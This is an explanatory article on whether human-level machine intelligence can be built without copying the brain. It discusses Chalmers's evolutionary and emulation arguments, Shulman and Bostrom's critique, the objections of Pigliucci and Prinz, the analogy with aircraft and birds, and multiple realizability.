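# Human-level machine intelligence without copying the brain: what the evolution of human intelligence shows

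## The question and the ideas it rests on

Natural selection produced human intelligence without a plan or any understanding of what it was making. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and philosophers of mind have long asked whether engineers can build a machine with the same breadth of ability, and whether they would have to copy the human brain to do it.

The origin of the human mind bears on both. In the biological account, the mind had no designer. If a designer far cleverer than any engineer had made it, its existence would reveal little about what engineers can achieve. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues that since evolution reached human-level intelligence without any prior intelligence or forethought, people, who have both, should in principle be able to reach it too, and much faster. This is the evolutionary argument. Chalmers himself lists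 ways to resist it, including the possibility that evolution needed an enormous amount of luck. Even if the argument holds, it leaves the method open. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out that the human case shows that an evolutionary search is one way to produce intelligence, but not that it is the only way or the easiest one for engineers.

### What counts as human-level

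Human-level generality is the ability to match people across nearly all cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar ones. A machine with this ability is usually called an artificial general intelligence (AGI). The definition allows some gaps because individual people have gaps too. It also allows uneven abilities, and Shulman and Bostrom expect most such machines to be uneven, since software already outperforms people in many fields. Bodily skill is not required. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) treat physical tasks as optional, though they allow that a machine might need a body to acquire some of its knowledge of the world. The most important part of the definition is that it includes unfamiliar tasks, because no developer can prepare a system in advance for every use. Morris and colleagues therefore treat the ability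 to learn new skills as essential.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) places AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, one step above zero on a six-step scale of generality. Systems at this step master one task but cannot carry the skill over even to closely related ones, so AlphaGo cannot use its skill at Go to play chess.

One example of a general ability is what *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls on-the-spot reasoning, which means solving new problems that habit and learned routines cannot handle alone. One of the skills it lists under this ability is working out an unstated rule from feedback. For example, a person sorts a series of objects, hears only "right" or "wrong" after each choice, and has to discover whether the rule depends on colour, shape or something else. A child learning a playground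 game and a mechanic looking for a fault use the same skill.

Definitions of human-level intelligence differ on which people the machine should match. Hendrycks and colleagues choose a well-educated adult. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and would compare machine and sample on ten faculties, from perception and memory to social cognition. The choice greatly affects how demanding the standard is. A system above the sample's median on all ten faculties would match at least half of the sample on each, while one at the 99th percentile would match almost everyone. The choice matters less for an argument from evolution, because much of the gap between an average adult and an expert comes from schooling and practice rather than natural selection. *AI Must Embrace Specialization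 via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes the more radical objection that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, but people could still serve as the standard even if that were right.

All these standards measure what a system can do. For his own argument, Chalmers likewise measures intelligence wholly by behaviour and dispositions to behave, and sets aside whether the machine is conscious. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could pass every test of ability and feel nothing, but the answer would not change what the machine can do.

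*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) objects to a standard based on performance because benchmarks can stand in for an ability without measuring it. Some benchmarks do fail in this way. A system that saw the answers during training can score well despite having learned little, which is why Burnell and colleagues want private test questions and outside auditors. But the objection applies only to bad tests, because a disposition covers what a system would do with tasks nobody has set yet, where memorised answers don't help.

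### Possible, feasible and near

People debating machine intelligence often treat three claims as one: that a machine with human-level generality is possible in principle, that people could build one with resources they can obtain, and that they will do so soon.

The claim that human-level machine intelligence is possible requires the fewest assumptions. Anyone who accepts that the brain is a physical mechanism already accepts most of it, because the brain is then an example of a mechanism with human-level intelligence. Chalmers thinks the main remaining objection comes from a strong form of dualism, the view that parts of the mind are nonphysical but still influence what the brain does. He finds little evidence for this view, though he does not consider the matter entirely settled.

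Feasibility is much harder to show. Shulman and Bostrom consider a sceptic who insists that intelligence could evolve inside a computer only in a virtual world accurate down to microscopic physics. Such a simulation is logically possible, but they judge the computing power it would take to be utterly out of reach. (They also doubt that anyone would need it.) So a claim of feasibility has to come with an account of the computing power, data, money and years of work required.

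Predictions that human-level AI is near have a poor record. The statistician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" would exist by 2000. Chalmers, writing in 2010, was more cautious. By "before long" he meant within centuries; he thought human-level AI before 2100 more likely than not, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) hold in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it has already arrived. According to Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California, they argue that current language models meet reasonable standards for general intelligence. A missed date is evidence against the forecaster's method. AI research has had a long run of missed dates, which should also lower confidence that human-level AI is feasible with the methods of the day, but doesn't affect whether it is possible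 at all.

The existence of human intelligence comes close to showing that human-level machine intelligence is possible. To conclude that it is also feasible, one must assume that engineers can do at least as well as evolution at producing intelligence, and to conclude that it is near, one also needs a forecast of how fast they will work.

### How much of the brain to copy

Plans for building such a machine also differ in how much they copy from the brain, and whole brain emulation copies the most. It would simulate a particular brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. Engineers would map the neurons and their connections, model how each neuron responds to its inputs, and run the result on a computer. They would need an accurate map and a good enough model of the parts, but no theory of intelligence.

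In a looser kind of copying, engineers learn how the brain solves a problem and use the same principle in a machine with different materials and a different layout. For example, the designers of convolutional neural networks, a family of programs for recognising images, borrowed a pattern of connections from the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight.

Another approach takes nothing from the brain except the proof that intelligence exists. One example is writing an intelligent program by hand, with a database of facts about the world. Chalmers doubts that this will succeed, but he keeps open several other routes, including machine learning, in which a simple initial system acquires its abilities through exposure to the right sort of environment.

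Real systems can be hard to place on this scale. Morris and colleagues describe the networks behind modern machine learning as only loosely inspired by the brain, and they note that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, has succeeded without learning as humans do. Yet language models learn from text that people wrote, so they draw heavily on the brain's output even though they take little from its structure. Artificial evolution is also hard to place, because it imitates the process that made brains but its results need not resemble a brain.

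### How natural selection works

Natural selection requires variation, heredity and unequal reproduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives the example of wolves. Some wolves have longer legs than others, and long-legged parents tend to have long-legged pups. Long-legged wolves sometimes catch prey that shorter-legged ones would have narrowly missed, so they eat better and, on average, leave more pups. The next generation contains slightly more long-legged wolves, and the process repeats. Mutations, which are copying errors and other changes in the genetic material, keep supplying new variants. Over very many generations, small differences of this kind can add up to an eye or a brain.

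A variant spreads because its bearers left more offspring in the conditions they met, not because it will be useful later. Selection therefore favours greater intelligence only when it leads to more offspring. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a better brain can use more energy or take longer to mature, and that these disadvantages may outweigh the benefits of smarter behaviour. An animal likely to die young also has little time to benefit from learning.

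### Neural networks and how engineers train them

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns numbers into other numbers, for instance the brightness of each point in a photograph into the probability that the photograph shows a cat. It consists of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed rule (such as replacing a negative total with zero) and passes the result to the next layer. The weights, or parameters, determine what the network does. Engineers choose the layout, but a training method sets the weights, because a large language model has billions of them, too many to choose by hand.

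Gradient descent is the usual method for training a neural network. It requires a measure of error, such as the distance between the network's answer and the correct answer. For each weight, it calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and how steeply. It then changes all the weights together, by a small step, in the direction that reduces the error fastest, and repeats the calculation with new examples. Gradient descent improves a single network through many small corrections, without comparing it to rival networks.

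An evolutionary algorithm compares rival solutions to a problem. It starts with a population of candidates and scores each with a fitness function, a rule that measures how well a candidate does the job. It keeps the better ones, produces new candidates by altering or combining them at random, and scores again. The algorithm needs only the scores, not information about which change would help, so engineers can use it on problems where the error has no smooth slope to follow. However, scoring takes a lot of computation. Shulman and Bostrom observe that it is typically the most computationally demanding part of the algorithm, and that to score a candidate for intelligence, a computer might have to simulate how its brain develops, learns and thinks.

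In reinforcement learning, the learner tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that are rewarded, instead of imitating examples. AlphaGo first learned from the games of professionals, then used reinforcement learning by playing against itself. The reward in self-play was a win, which comes only at the end of a long game, so it is hard to tell which moves contributed to it. Over very many games, the moves that tend to lead to wins stand out. Reinforcement learning often uses gradient descent too, to adjust the weights in response to the rewards.

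Pretraining is the first stage in making a language model. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word or fragment of a word that might come next. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. The text is mostly human writing, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime. Skill in a subject helps the network predict text about it. For example, a network that can do some chemistry can better predict the last line of a worked chemistry problem. Developers usually train the model further after pretraining, often by reinforcement learning.

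### The main positions

Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec hold that engineers can produce human-level intelligence because evolution, with no foresight, already has. Many who agree add that general intelligence does not depend on the brain's particular design, so engineers can use any method that works. Others accept that a machine could reach human-level intelligence but expect engineers to fall short until they build in principles that brains use and current machines lack. Still others deny that any machine can do what a living brain does, because they think intelligence depends on being alive, having a body, or some process in the brain that no machine can reproduce.

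## The argument that evolution shows it can be done

### Turing's child machine and Moravec's birds

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind, rather than an adult's, and then educating it. He pictured the child's brain as something like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages, and hoped so little mechanism would be easy to program. He guessed that educating the program would take about as much work as educating a human child.

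Turing did not expect anyone to find a good child machine at the first attempt. An experimenter would have to build one, teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. In Turing's comparison with evolution, the structure of the child machine corresponds to the hereditary material, changes to that structure correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement corresponds to natural selection. He hoped that the experimenter would be faster than evolution, because mutations are random, whereas a person who can trace the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that would fix it.

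Turing's scheme has an outer process that searches for a good learner and an inner process in which each candidate learns. He modeled the outer process on evolution, but he did not offer evolution's success as evidence that engineers would succeed.

The roboticist Hans Moravec made this argument in a 1976 essay and in several later works. In a passage that Shulman and Bostrom quote, he wrote that nature's several examples of intelligence "should give us great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order". He compared building intelligent machines with heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people managed it. He put great weight on there being several examples. Several successes are harder to dismiss as a fluke than one, and octopuses and crows, for instance, became clever in lineages that separated from the human one long ago.

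In Shulman and Bostrom's reconstruction, the argument also includes a comparison between human engineering and evolution. On this version, engineering already far exceeds evolution in some fields and will probably overtake it in the others before long, so engineers will be able to make whatever evolution has made. Moravec's examples from nature show that evolution can produce clever animals, but the claim that engineers are catching up with evolution in every field needs evidence from the history of engineering.

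### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers set the argument out in steps, so that critics would have to say which one they reject:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce human-level AI before long.
3. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from making intelligent systems they are capable of making, such as a nuclear war or a general decision to abandon the research. The exception for defeaters lets Chalmers move from the claim that people can make such systems to the claim that they will. He assumes that people will do something if they are able to, want to enough and are in reasonably favourable circumstances.

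A critic could deny that evolution produced human intelligence. More plausibly, a critic could accept that it did but argue that engineers cannot reproduce the means it used. Chalmers lists four things evolution may have needed: help from a superintelligent being, some other nonmechanical process, a history too complex to duplicate artificially, or an enormous amount of luck.

To clarify what such critics must deny, he adds a phrase to both premises, so that the argument starts from the claim that evolution produced human-level intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". Someone who believes that a god steered the mutations that led to the human brain could accept the original first premise and still deny that engineers could do the same. With the added phrase, this person has to reject the first premise. The disagreement is then about what happened in the past, and the step from evolution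 to engineers becomes more plausible because its starting point excludes divine help and extraordinary luck.

With the added phrase, "nonmiraculously" rules out extraordinary luck, so the first premise claims more than biologists have established. Fossils and genes show that human beings evolved, but they do not by themselves show that the outcome was likely. The phrase also does not address complexity. A history can be entirely mechanical, contain no freak accidents, and still be too long and intricate for anyone to repeat. A critic who stresses complexity can therefore accept the first premise in full and still reject the second.

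### The emulation argument beside it

Chalmers has another argument for the same conclusion, which starts from the brain as it is now:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If people emulate it, there will be human-level AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts follow laws and interact according to laws. Every other organ appears to fit this description, and he sees no reason to make an exception for the brain. To support the second premise, he claims that a simulation can approximate the physics of any machine as closely as anyone likes, and he points to steady progress in understanding and simulating biological mechanisms. The third premise is almost true by definition, because an emulation roughly reproduces a person's behaviour,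 and he measures intelligence by behaviour.

The evolutionary argument depends on how the brain arose, and it would fail if that history were sufficiently improbable. The emulation argument avoids this problem, because engineers could copy a brain that works mechanically even if it had come about through a one-in-a-trillion accident. However, the evolutionary argument does not depend on neuroscience, since engineers who took an evolutionary route would not have to map a brain or find out which details of a neuron matter to thought.

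Neither argument requires a theory of intelligence. In a symposium on Chalmers's paper, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander objected that people would need complete knowledge of their own minds to design a machine cleverer than themselves. Chalmers replied that engineers could emulate a brain by brute force and work out the theory afterwards, by experimenting on the emulation. Artificial evolution and machine learning might follow a path unlike the one that led to human intelligence, so they would not require knowledge of the human mind either.

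The arguments also allow for machines other than conventional computers. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers disagrees, but adds that even if Penrose were right, engineers could build a device that used the same processes.

In his *Introduction* to the symposium, Awret (2012) sorts the critics by the premises they reject. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield and the AI researcher Francis Heylighen deny both that the brain is a machine in the relevant sense and that anyone will be able to emulate it. These denials don't refute the evolutionary argument unless Greenfield and Heylighen can also show that no other kind of machine could reach human-level intelligence. The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky rejects both the emulation argument and the evolutionary argument. He doubts that a simulation can follow microscopic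 physics arbitrarily closely, and he thinks that both the brain and its evolution may be too complex to imitate.

Chalmers answers Plotnitsky about the brain with a rough timetable, which he admits is guesswork. He expects researchers to simulate individual cells and their connections very well by the end of this century. He allows another century for whatever else inside neurons and in the brain's overall layout matters to intelligent behaviour, and a third century for the body and its surroundings. He finds the question harder for evolution, because hundreds of millions of years of evolution involve far more complexity than the brain they produced. He answers that engineers need only a process that resembles evolution in the relevant way, by producing an intelligent system, and need not reproduce its history.

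This answer is weaker than it looks, because if the artificial process resembles evolution only in producing intelligence, the claim that engineers can find such a process just repeats the conclusion. The evolutionary record can support the claim only if the artificial process also shares whatever made natural selection succeed, and nobody knows exactly what that was. Chalmers says he has no decisive argument here, but he would be surprised if intelligence depended on a degree of complexity that people could not replicate within centuries. He also notes that artificial evolution had strong results within its first few decades.

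Chalmers rested his case mainly on emulation and gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role because of worries about complexity and luck. This makes sense for his purpose, since one sound argument is enough to show that human-level AI will come. But emulation works by copying a brain, so it does not support the claim that engineers can reach human-level generality by other means. That claim has to depend more on the evolutionary argument.

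### Two ways to argue from evolution

Evolution's success could matter to engineers in two ways. It could indicate how hard the problem is, or it could supply a procedure for them to repeat. Shulman and Bostrom separate these and give each its own premises. They call one the argument from problem difficulty:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
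3. If this is non-hard for evolution, then producing human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.
5. Therefore, engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before long.

Shulman and Bostrom call intelligence non-hard to evolve if a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to brains like ours, so that evolution can produce such brains without extraordinary luck. The argument is about the set of all possible algorithms, meaning all the procedures that a brain or a computer might follow. It concerns how hard it is to find the algorithms in this set that yield human-level intelligence on hardware people could build, given that some exist.

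Biologists and computer scientists often picture such a search as a walk over a landscape in which height represents how well each candidate performs. A walker who sees only the ground underfoot can reach the top of a long, even slope by always stepping upward, but can find a lone pillar on a flat plain only by chance. Evolution, like this walker, cannot see ahead. If it reached human intelligence without unusual luck, there must be slopes that lead there, and engineers may be able to climb them too.

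Shulman and Bostrom consider the first premise well established and are willing to grant the fourth. Much of their paper is about the second, because evolution may have been lucky. They also warn about the third, which compares evolution with engineers.

Nothing in the history of life shows how good people are at designing minds. Someone who believes that engineers can match evolution at this task must have other grounds for optimism, such as the general growth of human problem-solving skill or AI researchers' record of finding new methods. Shulman and Bostrom say that this optimism needs its own evidence and that defenders of the argument should state it as a premise. Otherwise the argument risks assuming what it sets out to prove. If a sceptic doubts that engineers can build a human-level mind, replying that they can do whatever evolution can do, minds included, only contradicts the sceptic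 without giving a reason.

Too much optimism about AI researchers makes the argument from problem difficulty unnecessary. If they could solve even problems that are extremely difficult for evolution, they would succeed however hard intelligence had been to evolve. The argument is useful only to someone who thinks that engineers can probably solve the problem if it is fairly easy but would probably fail if it were extremely hard.

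The record of engineering gives this premise mixed support. Aircraft fly faster than any bird, but no factory makes anything that builds itself from soil, water and air, as a tree does. A defender would have to explain why designing a mind is more like making something fast than like making something that grows. Turing's remark about the experimenter points to better support, because it concerns how people search rather than just expressing confidence in them. People can diagnose a fault, abandon a poor design and start again from another, none of which natural selection can do on purpose. These advantages give engineers a better chance than a blind search with the same resources, but they don't show that engineers have those resources.

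Shulman and Bostrom's other version, the argument from evolutionary algorithms, makes resources the central issue. It keeps the premises that evolution produced human intelligence and that doing so was non-hard for evolution, and then continues:

3. Before long, people will be able to run evolutionary algorithms on computers fast enough to repeat, within a human timescale, all the optimization that natural selection carried out on the way to human intelligence.
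4. Therefore, people will before long be able to produce results comparable to some of evolution's, including systems with human-level intelligence.

Optimization here means trying variants and keeping the better ones. Natural selection did this across vast populations over geological time, and the new premise is that computers will be able to do as much optimization in years or decades. This version of the argument doesn't rely on engineers being inventive, since in principle they could set up the search and wait. It also specifies a method, so other people can work out how much computing it would take.

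Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simply rerunning evolution would take so much computation that it would remain far out of reach even after another century of growth in computing power at the historical rate. Engineers could certainly search more efficiently than nature did, but nobody can say in advance how much computation they would save. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that they would save enough to make the argument succeed, and note that its defenders would have to rely on the argument from problem difficulty.

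That retreat replaces a claim that critics can check with one that they mostly cannot. A shortage of computing power would refute the claim that engineers can rerun evolution, but not the claim that they will find some method or other. Anyone who relies on the argument from problem difficulty therefore has to supply the missing evidence about engineers, and that evidence can ultimately come only from what engineers have built.

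### The objections of Pigliucci and Prinz

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present his case in a talk and rejected nearly all of it. Chalmers argued that human-level AI would be the first step in a "singularity", a rapid rise to machines far more intelligent than people, in which each generation of machines designs a better one. Pigliucci complained that Chalmers did not define intelligence, gave no positive reasons for his premises, and left it to his audience to prove him wrong. He also thought that allowing an exception for defeaters, meaning anything that prevents the outcome, left the conclusion with almost no content.

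The published paper answers some of these complaints. Chalmers defines human-level AI as AI at least as intelligent as an average human, and he gives the emulation and evolutionary arguments as his reasons for expecting it. He also limits defeaters to things that keep people from using a capacity they already have, so an inability to build the machine would not count as a defeater and would show that the argument is wrong.

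Pigliucci's point about defeaters still has some force because of money and computing power. In a footnote, Chalmers allows that a shortage of resources might count either as an unfavourable circumstance or as a sign that people never had the capacity. His later reply to critics lists resource limitations among the defeaters. On that reading, his conclusion would survive even if human-level AI proved too expensive for anyone ever to build. Readers who want to know whether it is feasible would do better to treat cost as part of the second premise, so that a prohibitive cost would refute the argument.

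Pigliucci also accused Chalmers of extrapolating from the growth of computing power. By his own account, Chalmers denied this at the talk. In the paper, Chalmers says that hardware trends are a poor guide because the main obstacle is finding the right algorithms, which he thought nobody had come close to doing. Pigliucci also held that raw speed was not the problem, but he went further and concluded that human intelligence may not be algorithmic in the way computer programs are, because machines already far surpassed people in speed and were still nowhere near intelligent. He was writing more than a decade before today's language models, so that evidence is now out of date. Pigliucci also accepts that intelligence results from the activity of a physical brain. If he is right about algorithms, engineers might need an unfamiliar kind of machine, but evolution would still have built such a machine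 by physical means.

In the talk, Chalmers suggested that machines of superhuman intelligence might come from simulated evolution in a virtual world. Pigliucci also objected that this confused natural selection with artificial selection, and physical evolution with virtual evolution. These differences are real. An evolutionary algorithm keeps whatever scores well on a test that somebody wrote, which is closer to dog breeding than to natural selection. Turing's analogy likewise puts the experimenter's judgement in place of survival.

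An experimenter can select for intelligence directly, whereas natural selection favoured it only when it helped animals to reproduce. But the experimenter has to write a test that only intelligent programs can pass, and a bad test will produce programs that are good at the test and little else. Natural selection needed no such test, because animals survived and reproduced, or failed to, in the real world. Its success is therefore only indirect evidence about artificial selection, and the strength of that evidence depends on how well engineers can write tests.

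In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, from the same symposium, the philosopher Jesse Prinz says that Chalmers's argument "proves both too much and too little". He thinks it proves too much because the same reasoning implies that the singularity has already happened. According to Chalmers, this objection draws on Bostrom's simulation argument. If civilisations tend to develop superintelligent machines, those machines will probably run simulations containing far more people than ever lived outside one, so we are probably simulated ourselves. Prinz adds that our creators would probably destroy us before we could build machines that threatened them. Even if we are not simulated, disease, environmental damage or weapons may end humanity first.

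Chalmers has some sympathy with the simulation argument but finds flaws in Prinz's use of it. He thinks superintelligent beings would probably run millions of simulations at once, leave them unattended and collect statistics at the end, much as scientists do now. They might also be able to stop anything inside from getting out, in which case they would have little reason to fear what their simulated people built. Chalmers counts disease and war as defeaters, and he accepts a conclusion that holds only in their absence.

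Prinz's objection is a reason to doubt that humanity will live to see the singularity, but it does little to weaken the inference from evolution to engineering. If human beings are simulated, somebody has already produced human-level intelligence inside a computer, which is what the evolutionary argument tries to show is possible. If humanity destroys itself first, it will have run out of time for a task that may have been within its powers.

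### What an existence proof leaves open

In mathematics, an existence proof shows that something with a certain property exists, sometimes without showing how to find it. Unless something nonphysical takes part in human thought, human beings are an existence proof that a physical system can have general intelligence, and any supposed proof that this is impossible must contain a mistake. Evolution, a process without foresight, produced such a system at least once, after roughly four billion years.

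The argument leaves the choice of method almost entirely open. Nature provides an example of a brain and of a search that led to one, but not of a mind programmed line by line or a blank network that learned from written text. Methods that differ from nature's need their own evidence, and the more they differ, the less the human case supports them.

We also can't learn much from evolution about the resources needed to produce intelligence. It took place across a whole planet over billions of years and, as Shulman and Bostrom remark, a physically realistic world for testing organisms was available "for free". If luck played no great part, that history sets an upper limit on the resources needed, but the limit is much too high to help anyone plan a project. A method that needs fewer resources may well exist, but evolution's success is not evidence for one.

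The evolution of human intelligence is no evidence of when engineers will match it. Moravec's "in short order", Chalmers's "before long" and Shulman and Bostrom's "before too long" are assumptions about how fast engineers work. The same was true of flight. People failed for centuries to build a flying machine while birds flew overhead. Birds were as good a proof in 1500 as in 1900 that flight was possible, so a forecaster with no other evidence could not have told in either year how soon people would succeed.

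Chalmers acknowledges the poor record of such forecasts and quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis: "A year spent in artificial intelligence is enough to make one believe in God". The joke reverses the evolutionary argument by suggesting that the difficulty of building a mind could make people doubt that evolution produced one. Chalmers takes the failures as a reason for caution, but he still thinks that, on balance, the considerations clearly favour the view that human-level AI will eventually be possible.

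## The argument that a general intelligence need not be built like a brain

Many people who accept the evolutionary argument also think that engineers can ignore most of the brain's design. An intelligent system takes in information, keeps some of it and uses it to choose what to do. If a machine did this as well as a person, it would not matter whether it contained neurons, transistors or brass wheels. On this view, engineers have to reproduce what the brain does but can leave out any part of its construction that doesn't affect how well it works.

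Much of the brain's construction may make no difference to its intelligence. A brain has to grow from a single cell, live on what the blood brings it and fit inside a skull that an animal can carry. Shulman and Bostrom remark that engineers can run computers on electricity, so they do not have to reinvent the molecules that supply cells with energy. It is much harder to tell which of the remaining features matter. The invention of the aeroplane is the standard example of engineers solving a problem like this.

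### Flight without feathers

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), the AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford used the history of flight to argue that AI should stop trying to imitate people. For centuries, would-be aviators tried to build a mechanical bird, and some put a beak on the front. Flapping wings appear in Leonardo da Vinci's notebooks and again in a 1911 textbook on aircraft design, when fixed-wing aeroplanes had been flying for years. Hayes and Ford think the early imitators were sensible, because nobody knew how birds flew and copying as much of a bird as possible was a way to find out which features were essential.

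Aircraft designers did take some things from birds. Otto Lilienthal, who flew gliders in Germany in the late nineteenth century, modeled their wings and tails on bird anatomy. According to a post by ai dan on the forum LessWrong, the Wright brothers spent a lot of time studying birds and developed simple models of lift, which they tested in wind tunnels.

But the Wrights left out the feathers and the flapping. A bird's wing both holds the bird up and drives it forward, whereas the Wrights used a fixed wing for lift and an engine with propellers for thrust. Hayes and Ford stress that the brothers solved lift, power-to-weight ratio, sideways stability and steering as separate problems, one at a time. Their solutions included box kites, launch catapults and vertical fins, none of which has a counterpart in a bird.

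They could leave so much out because lift does not depend on it. The standard formula for the lift on a wing is

L = ½ρv²SC

where ρ is the density of the air, v is the wing's speed through it, S is the wing's area, and C is a number that engineers measure for each shape of wing and each angle at which it meets the air. Feathers and muscles matter only if they change one of these quantities, so a designer can replace them with anything that gives the same values. Designers also had a clear test of success. A machine either stayed in the air or came down, and they could measure the lift of a model wing before anyone risked a flight.

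Aerodynamic theory was far from complete when the first aeroplanes flew. Hayes and Ford say that it advanced quickly only once researchers had artificial flyers to experiment on. They say people discovered the aerofoil, the cross-section that gives a wing its lift, in artificial wings and only then recognised it in a gull's, because a real bird's wing is too complex and flexible to suggest the idea. This history helps the case for AI because it suggests that engineers can drop features of the natural model before they have a finished theory, provided they can measure the effects. The LessWrong post *brains planes blimps and algorithms* instead argues from the same history that AI researchers should begin with animal brains, because the Wrights began with a rough intuition from bird wings.

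### How far the comparison holds

In a later talk, Ford (2019) argued that the laws of thought apply to both people and machines, just as the laws of aerodynamics apply to any wing, natural or artificial. He suggested that computation may do for thought what air does for a wing.

So far, AI researchers have not derived anything like the lift formula from the theory of computation. They can use the theory to work out which problems a computer can solve at all and how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, but not which programs would be generally intelligent or which features of the brain they can safely leave out. Developers of language models do have formulas, called scaling laws, that relate a model's size and training data to how accurately it predicts text. But they cannot use these formulas to predict which abilities will come with greater accuracy.

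Tests of intelligence are also less decisive than tests of flight. Hayes and Ford complain that the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation, can't measure partial progress, because a machine that reveals itself in a tenth of what it says will almost always fail. Modern benchmarks do measure partial progress, but leaked answers can inflate their scores, a problem that wind tunnel tests don't have.

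We also don't know whether general intelligence can be split into problems that engineers can solve one at a time. Hayes and Ford doubt that a collection of AI techniques could ever pass the Turing test. They expect such a collection to be superhumanly good at some things and oddly inept at others. They accept this because they want AI to extend human abilities, as hydraulic power extends muscles, and they are happy with machines that excel at a single task. Their version of the comparison is therefore a good argument for building machines unlike brains, but it gives little reason to think that such machines will match people at nearly everything.

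Aircraft do not match birds at everything either. Hayes and Ford doubt that one will ever land on a branch or scoop a fish from the ocean. If generality is more like these feats than like speed, it may depend on many features of the brain working together, and engineers would have to copy some of them. Hayes and Ford also thought that human conversation might always be beyond computers, but language models now converse fluently. They learned to do so from human writing, but they have no biological parts, so conversation, at least, does not require a machine built like a brain.

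The roboticist Rodney Brooks uses the history of flight to argue that human-level AI is further away than most forecasters think. He compares AI research since 1956 to hot-air balloons, tethered kites and gliders. A balloon is not modelled on birds, but it stays up because hot air is lighter than cold air, and making it bigger could not have turned it into an aeroplane. Engineers who depart from nature's design can therefore make progress and still be working on the wrong kind of machine.

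### One task, different machinery

The neuroscientist David Marr, who studied vision, distinguished three levels at which one can describe an information-processing system. The computational level covers what the system works out and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents the information and what steps it follows. The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

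Suppose a customer buys two items, at 27 and 15 pence. At the computational level, the shop's till has to add the prices, because the customer owes the total, and the result must be 42 whichever item comes first. Several algorithms can do this. A cashier with a pencil adds 7 and 5, writes down 2, carries 1 and then adds the tens. An electronic till represents the prices in binary, as 11011 and 01111, and carries in a similar way to get 101010, which is 42. A child might count up fifteen steps from 27. At the implementational level, the adding may happen in a brain, in transistors or in the toothed wheels of an old mechanical till.

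The methods give the same results but differ in speed and in how they go wrong, since the child may lose count and a wheel may jam. A shopkeeper who wants only the total can ignore these differences if the answer comes quickly enough and is nearly always right.

Whole brain emulation copies the brain at the implementational level, in enough detail to reproduce its algorithms too. Engineers who borrow one of the brain's principles copy part of an algorithm. Supporters of the functional argument hold that a match at the computational level is enough. But nobody can yet say what a general intelligence computes as exactly as one can say what a cash register computes.

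Philosophers know the idea behind the functional argument as multiple realizability, the thesis that one mental capacity can be carried out by physically different systems. Hilary Putnam introduced it to the philosophy of mind in 1967, to attack the theory that every kind of mental state is identical with some kind of brain state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* sets out his argument in this form:

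1. At least some kinds of mental state can be realized by distinct physical kinds.
2. If a kind of mental state can be realized by distinct physical kinds, it is not identical with any one of them.
3. Therefore, at least some kinds of mental state are not identical with any one physical kind.

Putnam's example was pain, which seems to occur in mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses despite the differences between their nervous systems. Memory is a better example for a discussion of ability, because it can be tested without knowing what the animal feels. In *Multiple Realizability*, an encyclopedia entry, Polger (2024) notes that memory depends on the hippocampus in people and on mushroom bodies, a very different kind of structure, in bees. He adds that people might one day extend their memories with silicon chips.

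People and bees are supposed to be actual cases of the same capacity in different machinery, whereas a chip with that capacity is so far only a possibility. Engineers need such a chip to be possible, and the best evidence that it is comes from actual cases.

### Are there real cases?

Polger and Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), argue that the evidence for actual cases is much weaker than most philosophers suppose. They set four conditions. Applied to minds and brains, these say that two creatures realize the same mental capacity in different ways if:

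1. psychologists would class the capacity as the same in both;
2. neuroscientists would class the machinery behind it as different;
3. the features that make the machinery different are among those that give each creature the capacity;
4. the differences go beyond ordinary variation between individuals of one type.

Polger and Shapiro illustrate the conditions with corkscrews. A waiter's corkscrew has a single hinged lever, and another common design has two. Both pull corks, but by different mechanisms, so they are different realizations of a corkscrew. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design are not different realizations, because the metal does not affect how the cork comes out.

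Some famous examples fail these conditions. Experimenters rewired developing ferrets so that signals from their eyes went to the auditory cortex, which normally processes sound. The ferrets could still see, apparently using the wrong tissue, but they saw much less well than normal ferrets, and their auditory cortex had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex. In a review of the book, the philosopher Janet Levin (2016) reports that the ferrets' sight resembled normal sight to the degree that the cells had rearranged themselves into the normal structure.

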